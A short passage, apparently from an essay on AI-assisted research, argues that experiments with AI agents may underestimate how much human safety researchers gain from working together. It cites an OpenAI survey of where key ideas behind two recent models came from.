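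Results for agents may not apply to people, since copies of one model have less to learn from each other than colleagues do. Today's agents may also contribute few of the key ideas in research. When OpenAI asked its specialists where the key ideas behind two recent models had come from, the safety researchers credited people with all of them, while some pre-training researchers said they had worked out a few with an agent. If safety researchers mainly help each other come up with ideas, an experiment with today's agents would underestimate how much these researchers gain from working together.
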